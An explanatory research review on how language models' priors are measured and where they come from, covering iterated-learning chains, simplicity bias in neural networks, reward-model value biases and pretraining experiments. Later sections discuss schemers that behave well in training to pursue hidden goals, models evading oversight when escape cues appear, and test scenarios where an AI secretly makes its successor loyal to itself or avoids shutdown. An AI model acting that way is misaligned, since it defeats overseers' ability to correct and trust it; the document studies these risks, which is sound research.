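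Yan and colleagues used a meta-analysis of Trust Games as the human benchmark. Players returned an average proportion of 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. GPT-4.1 came closest to this distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The distributions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each had two peaks. Chains run with different assistants therefore produced different distributions from the same task and prompt. The benchmark is imperfect because it records what people did in the game, not what they would predict, and its spread probably reflects differences between experiments as much as differences between people.

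Forecasting other players' honesty is not the same as being honest. A generous player might expect little of others and still return half. Yan and colleagues therefore also had models play as B, after seeing one earlier interaction, and decide how much to return. They used three priors to predict GPT-4.1's decisions:

| Prior | Typical error | Correlation with decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.161 | 0.794 |
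| Human | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| Elicited from GPT-4.1 | 0.119 | 0.823 |

The elicited prior does best, which is some evidence that GPT-4.1's expectations are related to its behavior. But the human average does nearly as well, so the test is only weak evidence that the chains measured something specific to this model.

The result also depends on how the prompt describes the players. When Yan and colleagues replaced the neutral player A with a particular person or profession, GPT-4.1's mean ranged from 0.298 to 0.447. They also tested descriptions of A as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. The mean was 0.18 when A was cold and incompetent, 0.20 when cold and competent, 0.35 when warm and incompetent, and 0.45 when warm and competent. GPT-4.1 evidently has a separate trustworthiness prior for each description of the situation.

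Chains can use pictures as well as numbers. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) uses pictures of faces. An image generator makes two versions of a face that differ in one feature, a model picks the one that better fits a word such as "trustworthy", and the winner goes into the next comparison. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each ran ten chains per word, with 2,000 choices in each chain. The chains revealed familiar biases and some that direct questions had missed.

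### Reading the prior from answer probabilities

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, do without a chain. They ask a model many questions with the same K possible answers and record the probability it gives each answer. For question i and answer k, they compute a log-ratio that compares the answer with the last one on the list:

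y_ik = log P(answer k | question i) − log P(answer K | question i)

They then assume that each log-ratio has three parts:

y_ik = u_k + δ_ik + noise

Here u_k is the model's standing preference for answer k over answer K, and δ_ik is the evidence that question i provides. If θ_k is the prior probability of answer k, then u_k = log(θ_k / θ_K).

In their experiments the questions are meant to provide no evidence, so δ is zero. The best estimate is then

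u_k = (sum of y_ik over all questions) / (m + τσ²)

where m is the number of questions, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ is the strength of a mild starting assumption that all answers are equally likely. With many questions this is simply the average log-ratio. For example, if two answers have average log-ratios of 0.7 and −0.4 relative to a third, the three prior probabilities are 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27.

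As a check, Cheng and colleagues gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far each letter had been shifted in the alphabet. Random strings contain no message, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible. The models still gave some shifts clearly higher probability than others. Gemma 3 4B concentrated its probability on a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher moves letters by three, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely.

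They then used a benchmark of social stereotypes, keeping only the questions that don't give enough information to answer. A question might mention an older and a younger colleague and ask which one is forgetful. The possible answers are the stereotyped one, the opposite one, and "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar scores on the benchmark's usual measure of bias for questions about disability and about religion, but for different reasons. For disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both of the other answers. For religion, it mostly chose "unknown", and most of the remaining probability went to the stereotyped answer. The usual score therefore mixes overconfidence with prejudice, which a developer would probably want to treat differently.

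There are two reasons to be cautious about this method. "Unknown" is the correct answer to these questions, so its probability partly measures how well the model reads, but the calculation treats the text as neutral. Also, in the formula Cheng and colleagues use, the uncertainty in u depends only on the number of questions, σ² and τ. With enough questions, the error bars would be narrow even if the model's preferences varied a great deal from one question to the next, yet Cheng and colleagues take narrow error bars as a sign that the priors are well identified.

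Cheng and colleagues say they do not assume models are Bayesian. Their prior is a summary of a model's answers, and calculating it requires access to answer probabilities, which not every developer provides. Using chains requires only the answers, but the method relies on a much stronger assumption about how the model produces them.

### Models that do not sample

A chain reveals a prior only if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* examines what happens when the answers aren't random draws, using a coin task from Zhu and Griffiths. The model sees the results of ten flips and predicts the number of heads in 100 more. A program then uses the predicted rate to simulate the next ten flips. In Zhu and Griffiths's experiment, GPT-4's chains drifted toward coins that always land heads or always land tails, much as chains of people do.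 Zhu and Griffiths took this result as GPT-4's prior.

A model without any such belief can produce the same pattern. Suppose it repeats the rate it sees, so that after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips might by chance contain eight heads, and it would then predict 80. The rate keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 100 percent, where it stays because every later flip gives the same result. On average, chance moves the rate up as much as down, so 70 percent of chains that start at seven heads end at "always heads". The outcome depends on the starting data and chance, and the prior doesn't affect it.

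The paper proposes starting chains from different numbers of heads and comparing where they end. Of the six models tested, GPT-4o-mini failed, since its final distribution depended on the start, as would be expected from copying. Chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50 percent from every start, and those of Llama 3.1 70B settled on lower rates. GPT-4o ended at "always heads" wherever it started. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which left "always heads" as the only state where its chains could get stuck. GPT-4o therefore passes the test, but its result doesn't show that it believes coins always land heads. In the lifespan task, the final distributions of all six models were independent of their starting points, so a model can sample in one task and calculate in another.

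The Trust Game chains have a related weakness. Yan and colleagues describe their prompt as asking for the posterior mean, so a model that follows it perfectly reports that mean instead of a random draw from the posterior. Its chain still converges to the prior's mean from any starting point, but with too little spread. If the prior has mean m and carries as much weight as k observations, its variance is m(1 − m)/(k + 1). With n observations per round, the chain's final variance is m(1 − m)n/(2nk + k² + n). The table applies these formulas to a learner whose prior matches the human results.

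| Learner's answer | Final mean | Final standard deviation | Start matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the posterior | 0.372 | 0.114 | No |
| Mean of the posterior | 0.372 | 0.078 | No |
| Fraction it has just seen | Same as the start | Very large: chains end at 0 or 1 | Yes |

The averages from the Trust Game are therefore more reliable than the shapes of the distributions, and the ranking of models by similarity to humans depends on both. The chains of faces need randomness too. Cherep and colleagues assume that the more strongly a model prefers one face to another, the more often it picks that face. If a model always picked the face it preferred, however slightly, the chain would reach a favourite and stay there, and we couldn't use it to measure how strong the preference is.

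### Do models update like Bayesians?

The model's answers must follow the right probabilities as well as being random. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires when they see biased coin flips, and that most of their errors come from poor priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones update more consistently. The results in *BayesBench* (2026) were more mixed. As models saw up to 100 flips, their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models stayed too close to 50 percent and large ones often moved too far toward 0 or 100. In a chain, the large models' error could grow with each call, because an exaggerated estimate produces more lopsided flips for the next one.

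Falck, Wang and Holmes devised a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). Suppose a model reads the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and estimates the chance that the next patient recovers. If it first invents results for 25 more patients, its estimate should on average stay the same, because the invented results contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In experiments with simulated coin flips, models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 mostly had this property when they invented 25 results after reading 50, but they violated it more often when they invented 100. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, possibly because of its instruction tuning. These models are old, but this kind of failure would make a chain drift, because a model's own output changes its beliefs. Short prompts in fresh conversations probably reduce the problem.

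Starting a new chat for each prompt causes a different problem, though. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90 percent with critics and the same film scoring at least 95 percent. The second cannot be more likely than the first. When each question came in a separate chat, the answers broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Chains of prompts use separate chats, so successive answers may not come from one consistent set of beliefs.

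Filbry and colleagues also gave models an explicit prior and all the information needed to update it. Models that had to answer immediately were far off. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could even handle problems without an exact formula when allowed to run code. Chain prompts ask for only a single number, which is close to the condition where models did worst. But letting a model reason would not fix the method, because a model that calculates its posterior correctly will tend to report the same number each time. Also, a model's skill with a stated prior does not imply that its quick answers come from an unstated one.

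Convergence also doesn't show that the model has a prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) points out that a chain has exactly one stationary distribution whenever every possible answer always has some probability, even if the model's answers contradict one another. When they do, the chain converges to a compromise between them, and the model may have no prior.

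A chain's endpoint can still help predict where chains of models end up, even if it doesn't equal a prior. But without a prior, we can't infer from the endpoint how the model will behave in other situations. If GPT-4.1 had a prior about trust, it should shape the model's behaviour in a different game or with a different number of examples, whereas a compromise between answers to one prompt could change with the prompt. Predicting new decisions, as Yan and colleagues did, is therefore a more informative test than checking that the chains converge.

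Choi and colleagues also propose a way to get random choices from a model that answers deterministically. A program picks a random stake between $0 and $100 and offers the model a bet that pays $100 if a new value is more plausible than the current one. A model that considers this 70 percent likely should accept any stake below $70, so it accepts 70 percent of the time, even though its answer to any given stake is fixed. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B seemed to accept and refuse bets at random. A larger model that reasoned before answering did somewhat better.

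### Telling the training stages apart

Apart from BERT, nearly all the models in these elicitation studies had been post-trained as assistants. Each result describes, at most, the prior of one such model under one prompt format. These results cannot show whether GPT-4.1's expectations about trust come from its pretraining text or from the answers its trainers rewarded.

Running the same chains on successive versions of one model could show this. The Allen Institute for AI has published five versions of its small model OLMo 2 1B: the base model, one from the end of each of three post-training stages (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), and the final release. All five have the same architecture and tokenizer. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) compares them on another question, whether a model playing a game repeats a move it has just seen fail. It presents the task to all five as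 plain text to continue, and to the four post-trained versions in their chat format as well. A study of priors would need the same precaution, because researchers who tested the base model with plain text and the post-trained versions only in chat could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of training.

For the Trust Game, the plain text could be a table of earlier pairs with the last entry missing. If the chains of all five versions ended at the same average, post-training would not have changed this prior. A jump in the average between the base model and the SFT version would suggest that the example answers changed it, and a jump at the next stage would suggest that the preference pairs did. The comparison would not reveal the architecture prior, because all five versions share the same architecture and pretraining text.

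Post-training can also change how a model answers without changing its prior. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for random numbers, the instruction-tuned version showed a bias, which they attribute to the tuning. If one version samples its answers and the next always gives its best guess, their chains will end differently even if they share a prior. Researchers would therefore have to vary the starting points at every stage and, since the weights are public, compare the answer probabilities directly. A model with only a billion weights might also be too weak to use the examples.

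No one appears to have published such a comparison for a value. The closest work, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), examines models' internal activity instead of running chains. It finds that patterns corresponding to broad moral concerns emerge during pretraining, and that post-training selectively rewires them instead of creating them. This indicates when a model learns to distinguish moral concerns. But a model can distinguish loyalty from betrayal without favouring either, and the result of a chain would depend on which one it favours.

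## What untrained and small networks show about the architecture

The chains in the previous section could not isolate the architecture prior because every model in them had already learned from text. Researchers can measure this prior directly in very small networks. They give a network random weights, record the function it computes (its output for every possible input), and repeat this millions of times. A function's prior probability is the share of draws that produce it.

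### Random weights favour simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random parameters for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in roughly one draw in 90. If that formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

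The common functions were simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and estimated how far the string could be compressed. A function that always answers "no" compresses to almost nothing, while a string of coin flips hardly compresses at all. The probabilities stayed below a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of function f, and a and b are constants for the network. The spread of the random weights made little difference, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

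A randomly initialized network is more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, but there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied how these two effects combine in a type of network whose simplicity bias weakens as the spread of the initial weights increases. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K. This cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity was about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but most initializations produced complex functions.

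The difference affected how well the networks generalized. Both learned from 64 of the 128 inputs and had to predict the outputs for the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 examples perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias predicted simple functions much better than the other one did, but both did badly on very complex functions.

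### Training mostly keeps the bias

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Gradient descent could have a bias of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network a million times, from new random weights each time, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 new images. They then estimated how often random weights that fit all 10,000 training images would produce each labelling. These frequencies are the Bayesian posterior given the architecture prior.

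Only 913 of the about 10^30 possible labellings appeared in both samples, but these accounted for 97.70 percent of the trained networks and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian sample. Other datasets and training algorithms gave broadly similar results, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size. The comparison did not include transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and the Bayesian sample relied on an approximation for very wide networks.

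This result helps answer whether trained networks sample from their posterior or pick its peak, which the mathematics of iterated learning left open. These networks behaved roughly like samplers across fresh random starts. A chain of such networks should therefore settle near the architecture prior without exaggerating it. If that prior is flat across levels of complexity, as in the strongly biased network, the chain would keep visiting both simple and complex functions.

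### Majority and parity in transformers

In a transformer, attention lets each position in the text gather information from other positions by taking weighted averages. This gives the transformer's simplicity bias a particular form, which an example with a committee of 101 members voting yes or no can illustrate. One network has to compute whether the motion passed (majority), and another whether the number of yes votes is even (parity). A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of members who could change the answer by switching their vote alone. For parity, the sensitivity is always 101, because any switch changes the answer. A single switch changes the majority only when the result is 51 to 50, so majority has zero sensitivity in 84 percent of all possible votes and an average sensitivity of about 8.

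Both rules take one line to state, but transformers learn majority well and have great difficulty with parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Averaging over 101 votes leaves each vote with about 1 percent of the influence, so a later step must magnify that small difference if one vote is to reverse the output. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides activations by their standard deviation, which makes small differences large when the standard deviation is close to zero. But Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights that achieve this usually produce a much less sensitive function. The problem disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results, such as a running tally.

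Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a related result for random weights. With probability one, a sufficiently wide transformer has, at every large enough input length, some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the network cannot be computing it. A function picked uniformly at random has such an input only about 63 percent of the time, so the greater number of insensitive functions does not fully explain the result. However, the theorem concerns very long inputs, and it also rules out copying the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

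Other designs have different biases. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that random LSTMs, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates a memory, computed parity on five-bit strings over 60,000 times as often as functions chosen uniformly at random would. Random transformers with 12 layers still leaned more towards low sensitivity than recurrent networks with one layer.

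### What comes from the design and what comes from the tasks

Engineers can change the bias by changing the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to shape this curve for each dataset. The best curves for classifying images were close to the standard ones, but new curves improved accuracy at predicting numbers and on data in tables by helping the networks learn more complex functions. When more than one feature of an image predicted the label, the choice of curve could also affect which feature a network used. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a question about values, because the training data did not determine which feature the network should use.

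*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to transformers. On addition and nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times faster, but a design tuned to one task often did worse than a standard transformer on another. On English text and computer code, the gains were small and carried over well between datasets. Modest changes to the design therefore seem to matter less for text than for arithmetic. But these experiments measured how well networks predict text, and two equally good predictors could differ in how they behave toward a user.

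A preference for simplicity can also come from the training tasks. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained a transformer on sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol or on the last three. Every one-symbol rule is a special case of a three-symbol rule, so both kinds can explain a sequence generated by a one-symbol rule. Given a new sequence of this kind in its prompt, the transformer predicted the next symbol from the last one alone. Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The three-symbol family spreads its probability over many more patterns, so it gives less to any one simple pattern.

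The transformer was trained on both kinds of sequence equally often. If every training sequence had come from a random three-symbol rule, the ideal predictor would have kept using the last three symbols. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to prefer the simpler rule from a mixture of tasks, but not that the architecture supplies this preference. GPT-4 also followed the simpler rule when its examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits", but it had already been trained on a vast amount of text full of simple patterns.

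### Small weights and short programs

Most training also includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the data push it away. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a link between small weights and short programs. The proof covers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights with fixed precision. Let K(f) now be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For complex functions, the smallest weights that can compute f satisfy

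‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, and δ is the smallest non-zero size a weight can have. If every non-zero weight has that size, the left side simply counts them. Each one carries about log₂ K(f) bits, mostly through its position among the zeros. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 such weights.

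The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may never find. It also doesn't extend to random weights. Musat showed that drawing the weights of a very large network of this type independently at random almost always gives either large weights or a network that never produces any output. The theorem makes it plausible that weight decay favours short programs, but it does not give a prior over the functions that language models learn.

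### What "simple" could mean for a value

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language matters little for very long programs, but it can decide which of two short programs is shorter. Similarly, what counts as simple for a network depends on its architecture. Parity, for example, is a very short program in any ordinary language, yet a transformer without a scratchpad has trouble learning it.

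Written in raw weights, the goal "do what the user wants" is far longer than "end every reply with the same word", because it has to include an account of what people are and how to tell what they want from what they write. But a network that has learned to predict conversations already contains much of that account, so the goal only has to refer to it.

Pretraining can change which of two goals is simpler, even when the architecture stays the same. In an invented example, suppose a network has a million concepts available. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, so a goal that combines "user" and "wants" takes about 40. If one in every thousand of the network's references is to "what this user wants", an efficient code could give the whole phrase 10 bits. A goal that people seldom write about would need a longer code. Nobody has measured such code lengths in a language model.

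Musat mentions a proposal by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland to measure a program's length given all the information the learner already has. For a value, the relevant length would be what it adds to a network that already understands people. A similar explanation may apply to fine-tuning, which seems to teach general traits more readily than narrow ones.

### Do simplicity and numbers favour unintended goals?

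Some AI safety researchers argue that the bias towards simplicity makes bad goals more likely. They worry about schemers, models that behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have both developed versions of the argument. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to behave well, while almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well in training. There are therefore more possible schemers, and the simplest of their goals may be simpler than the intended one.

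Carlsmith separates two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, we should expect training to produce a schemer because schemers are more numerous. In the "hazy" version, which he finds more convincing, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless something in training prevents it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong, yet trained networks do generalise. Other researchers rewarded a network for failing on new data and found some bad solutions close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids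 them. Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. In their view, a model learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a label that people give to the resulting behaviour.

The experiments with random weights support their objection to the strict version. Functions differ so much in probability that counting them equally is a poor guide to what training will find. But the number of functions still matters. In the weakly biased network of Mingard and colleagues, complex functions dominated because there were so many of them, although each of the simplest functions was far more probable individually. In the strongly biased network, the two effects cancelled. If goals followed the same pattern, a million unintended goals, each 20 bits longer than the intended one, would together have about the same prior weight as the intended goal.

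The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. A network that has merely memorised its training data fails when tested on new problems of the same kind. A schemer would solve them, so the same test can't detect it. Engineers have also had decades of feedback about overfitting, and Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at today's activation functions by trial and error on popular tasks. Engineers have had no comparable feedback about hidden goals.

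Belrose and Pope also argue from network biases that scheming is unlikely. They say a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues indicate that it could escape, whereas networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. The work on transformers gives this argument only limited support. The cues could be spread over thousands of tokens, so that no single token determines the output, as in a majority vote. The bias against sensitive functions also disappears when a transformer can write down intermediate results, as models that reason before answering routinely do.

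The experiments support the simplicity argument's premise that networks favour simple functions. They provide no evidence that unintended goals are simpler, since this depends on the concepts a network has learned. Belrose and Pope add that if "simple" means short in an efficient code, it just means "likely", so we would need to know which goals are likely before we could say which are simple.

A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is chosen. In the discussion below the post, a defender of counting arguments proposes sampling the weights of a gigantic transformer. The defender argues that very few of the resulting superintelligent networks would be friendly, and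 that making friendly ones common would require a lot of specific information. The post's author answers that very few DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would include legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both could be right, because training data supply a lot of specific information, and whether it is enough depends on what the data contain.

### Why the architecture alone cannot supply values

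None of these experiments measured values. Most of the networks classified bit strings, images or table rows, and those that learned from English were scored only on predicting it. A chain governed by the architecture prior alone would also need a source of language and knowledge of the world. If an untrained network wrote the first corpus, later networks would have only near-random tokens to learn from. If people wrote it, later networks would learn human values along with the language. By the time the human text had no remaining influence on the chain, its networks would also have no concept of a user or of honesty.

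Nobody has measured, for any value, how strongly the architecture affects which rule a model learns when its training text fits more than one. Models with broadly similar transformer designs gave quite different predictions in the Trust Game, which suggests that training data and post-training have more influence than the architecture.

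## Experiments that change the pretraining

Researchers can test whether pretraining text gives a model its leanings by training the same network several times and changing only the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this by varying the text about AI in the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. The web has many stories and essays about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a base model trained on them may predict the same conduct when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character. The alignment prior is one part of the pretrained prior.

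### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The researchers trained every model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material, in a stage called midtraining. One model used this text unchanged. For another, they removed pages with AI-related terms, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other pages. Two more models used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, choosing a harmful action in one model's set and the right action in the other's.

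The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The harmful action usually offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of harmful choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that list the actions in both orders. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

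The table gives misalignment rates, in percent, for the 2,671 scenarios. "Late" means that the synthetic text came only in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, at the end of base training. The last two columns are for the finished assistants, with a prompt that called the model either "an AI assistant" or "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Text about AI | Base model | Assistant | "Honest and harmless" assistant |
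|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 41 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Badly behaved AI added late | 74 | 48 | 43 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Well-behaved AI added late | 1 | 14 | 9 |

Adding text about well-behaved AI greatly reduced the base model's rate of misconduct. The rate fell from 40 to 6 percent in the scenarios without matching documents, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. Text about badly behaved AI had much less effect when it was spread throughout training, and none in the scenarios without matching documents. The model trained on ordinary web text chose misconduct 45 percent of the time, but this may reflect the lack of a clear leaning more than a leaning toward misconduct. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50 percent, and this model also had the strongest tendency to choose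 an action by its position in the list.

The late additions used less than a tenth as much synthetic text, yet they moved the base models further in both directions. The order of documents clearly matters for real networks, although an ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same posterior in any order. The same human text, supplied to every generation, could therefore produce different priors depending on when in training it appears.

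All the models then had the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. This shrank the gap that pretraining had made between the two late versions from 73 percentage points to 33. Oddly, the model with badly behaved AI throughout its training text ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, removing such examples is not always the safest choice.

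The effect was also fairly narrow. Scores for broad personality traits such as agreeableness hardly differed between the models, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. Fiction about kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The test scenarios and the synthetic documents were closely related, which probably helped. Each recipe had only one training run, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

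Even so, this is the clearest evidence so far about where a model's leanings come from. The models all had the same architecture, so the differences between them must come from the text, apart from chance variation between runs. The experiment also resembles one step of a chain, because other language models wrote all the synthetic documents. But the researchers told those models which action to depict, so the result doesn't show what they would have written without that instruction.

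### The judge has a pretrained prior too

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the original model's leanings survive this training. Some of them had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest and the one built on Meta's Llama, "Freedom".

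The new study covered ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 questions about the best or worst thing in the world. The researchers connected these words to values using psychologists' word lists for two broad concerns. The lists cover agency, which is about achieving one's own goals (words like "freedom" and "success"), and communion, which is about relationships (words like "love" and "family").

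The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. The difference was moderate and only relative, since both groups put communion first. The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, against 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

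A second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, both as the best thing and as the worst, so the difference may reflect word frequency more than respect for authority.

#### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words. The same split between agency and communion appeared in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and in their base versions, which have had no post-training.

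They also ran the mathematics of preference training in reverse. If a reward can turn one model into another, the difference between any two models can be written as a reward. For a word with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, they used the score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps rare words from dominating. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama scores 0.63. A word with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a much larger log-ratio but scores almost zero, because both models would almost never produce it. For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" came second to last, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

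#### Training on identical preferences

In the controlled experiment, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs on a different data set, closing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's, and its gap with Llama's persisted at the largest amount of data. Another team's reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text.

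The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they alone can't show that the bias began in pretraining. The evidence for that comes from the base models' probabilities. Llama and Gemma differ in both architecture and training text, so comparing them doesn't separate the architecture's prior from the effect of the text. Scoring single words is also very different from judging a full reply to someone who wants advice about leaving a job.

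These leanings matter for a chain because a judge often decides which outputs reach the next generation. Suppose half of a model's replies to such a person emphasise independence and half emphasise family. The judge compares random pairs and, when the two replies differ, picks the one about family 55 percent of the time. If each generation exactly copies the mix of winning replies, the share about family rises to 52.5 percent after one round and about 89 percent after twenty. The writing models in this example have no preference, so the shift comes entirely from the judge. A developer who replaces the writing model every generation but keeps the same judge could therefore still be passing on the judge's pretrained prior.

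### The elasticity claim

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training which disturbs an aligned model tends to move it back toward its pretrained behaviour. They call this property elasticity.

Their argument starts from the fact that training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text, because a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the largest data set.

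Ji and colleagues consider a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂, and a small amount of new data. Their theorem states that as the new data grow, the model's fit to both older sets gets worse, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in the distance between the model's output distribution and the data set's. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining set. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

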